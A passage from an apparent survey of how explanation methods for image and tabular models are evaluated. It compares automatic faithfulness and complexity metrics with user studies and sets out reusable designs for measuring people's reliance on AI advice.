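| Zero | Best on deletion | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from records with a chosen model output | Best on insertion and sparsity | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
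| Values drawn separately for each feature | Second most stable | **1.52** | 1.20 | **1.19** |
| Values from similar records | Least sparse | 1.23 | **1.58** | 0.99 |

The two versions that scored best on deletion and insertion were the ones people found most confusing. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

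No version reliably improved accuracy, although several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, relying on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show that analysts accepted more wrong outputs. The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. For the version with the best accuracy result, the true odds ratio could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 1.7. If an analyst is right 80% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to 87%.

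*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found that metrics also poorly predicted people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would change the output. The study had 167 people rate 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared their ratings with seven metrics, such as the number of features changed. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining metrics did not reliably improve the predictions. However, with at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. One of the five questions used for the overall rating also asked whether the model's prediction was accurate, which is not a property of the explanation.

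Ratings are an imperfect measure of usefulness. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a study of image explanations in which the ratings of one method correlated most strongly with the expected presence of an elephant's trunk. The paper advises against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

The newer studies mostly confirm that metric scores poorly predict how people respond, but faithfulness can still matter. It made a large difference when researchers varied it widely and people had only the heatmap to guide them. With photographs, however, people can often recognise the object themselves, and the differences between real methods may be too small to affect their decisions.

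### The case for automatic metrics

People are poor judges of whether an explanation is true of a model. In the watermark example, most viewers would prefer a heatmap that highlights the horse. *There is More to Attention* (2025) nevertheless argues that agreement with people should matter more than other criteria, because explanations are for people, and compares heatmaps with records of where people look. By that standard, a heatmap that highlights the horse would score higher than one that highlights the watermark. A deletion test also has flaws, but it at least checks how the network responds when pixels are removed.

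Dembinsky and colleagues point out that metrics are also inexpensive and need no participants. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 1,050 hours to judge the 378,000 results in LATEC. A developer can rerun a metric after every change to a model, whereas people who repeat an evaluation remember earlier cases. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

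Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using metrics to debug explanations, not to replace tests with people. For example, a team could use metrics to discard explanations that misrepresent the model before asking analysts to spend time on the rest.

### Compact heatmaps that count as complex

Complexity metrics are harder to defend in this way, because they are meant to measure how easily people can understand an explanation. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on AI in vehicles, measures sparsity with the Gini index and states that sparser attributions are easier for people to understand.

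LATEC's image results cast doubt on this. The complexity metrics ranked LRP as the simplest of 17 methods and Integrated Gradients as the third simplest. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12, although its maps looked cleaner to Klein and colleagues.

An entropy-based complexity metric can rate a scattered heatmap as simpler than a compact one. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A heatmap that marks one cell evenly has an entropy of ln 1,024 = 6.93. A heatmap that marks 500 equally bright pixels scattered over the whole image has a lower entropy, ln 500 = 6.21, so it counts as simpler even though a viewer would see specks everywhere instead of one patch.

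There is some evidence that viewers prefer the patch. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful, but kept Grad-CAM. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018), people answered 8,400 questions comparing maps of where viewers look in a picture. Compactness and a clean background influenced their choices. Those maps did not explain a model, so this evidence is indirect.

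*Saliency Cards* (2022), a proposal for documenting explanation methods, treats minimality and perceptual correspondence as separate qualities. Minimality is how few unnecessary features a map highlights, and perceptual correspondence is whether the signal people perceive reflects the features' real importance.

Klein and colleagues recommend new complexity metrics or careful user studies. A new metric could count connected patches instead of pixels. A simple map may still not be useful, because Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the network was right or wrong.

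### Sharing the parts of a user study

Researchers could also make user studies easier to repeat by sharing parts of them, as they already share metrics. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where 20 researchers worked on reusable experiments.

A questionnaire can measure whether people think they understand a model, while a prediction task measures whether they can anticipate its output. People can also report how much they trust a model, but their reliance on it has to be measured from their decisions. To do this, participants first decide alone, then see the AI's recommendation and decide again. Following a correct recommendation counts as appropriate reliance, rejecting it as under-reliance, and following a wrong one as over-reliance. A shared program could calculate all three from any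 study that stores the recommendation, the correct answer and both of the participant's decisions.

| Part of the study | What researchers can share | What depends on the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Questionnaires and rules for scoring reliance | Which measures matter, and what counts as good performance |
| Tasks | Predicting an output, or deciding before and after advice | The cases, the stakes and the expertise required |
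| Protocol | A comparison group without explanations, and separate results for right and wrong advice | How often the AI is wrong, and what participants learn about its accuracy |

The seminar designed three studies but did not run them. In one, nurses choose which patient gets an available intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI ranking that is right 80% of the time. One group sees only the ranking, and two other groups also see an explanation, with a different kind for each group.

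Another design is for auditing the fairness of an AI that screens job candidates. Stumpf and colleagues say that in such audits the auditor must understand the system, and the explanations must be faithful and stable and cover enough cases. They consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. Online participants could play the applicants, but stand-ins for hiring managers are harder to find.

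In the third design, experts see explanations while correcting an AI's labels for 20 tumour images, and developers retrain the model on the corrections. A comparison group does the same without explanations. Only about three of the labels are wrong, so each expert provides little information about which explanation works better. The study would therefore need many experts, who are hard to recruit.

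Shared questionnaires, like shared software defaults, can spread flaws. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a widely used scale for satisfaction with explanations has never had proper psychometric validation. Stumpf and colleagues warn that a common trust questionnaire includes concepts other than trust.

Researchers can also share participants' answers, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did with all 3,735 of theirs. If the data and models are public too, someone with a new metric can score the same explanations and compare the scores with those answers. Testing a new explanation method still requires new participants, because nobody has yet made decisions using its explanations.
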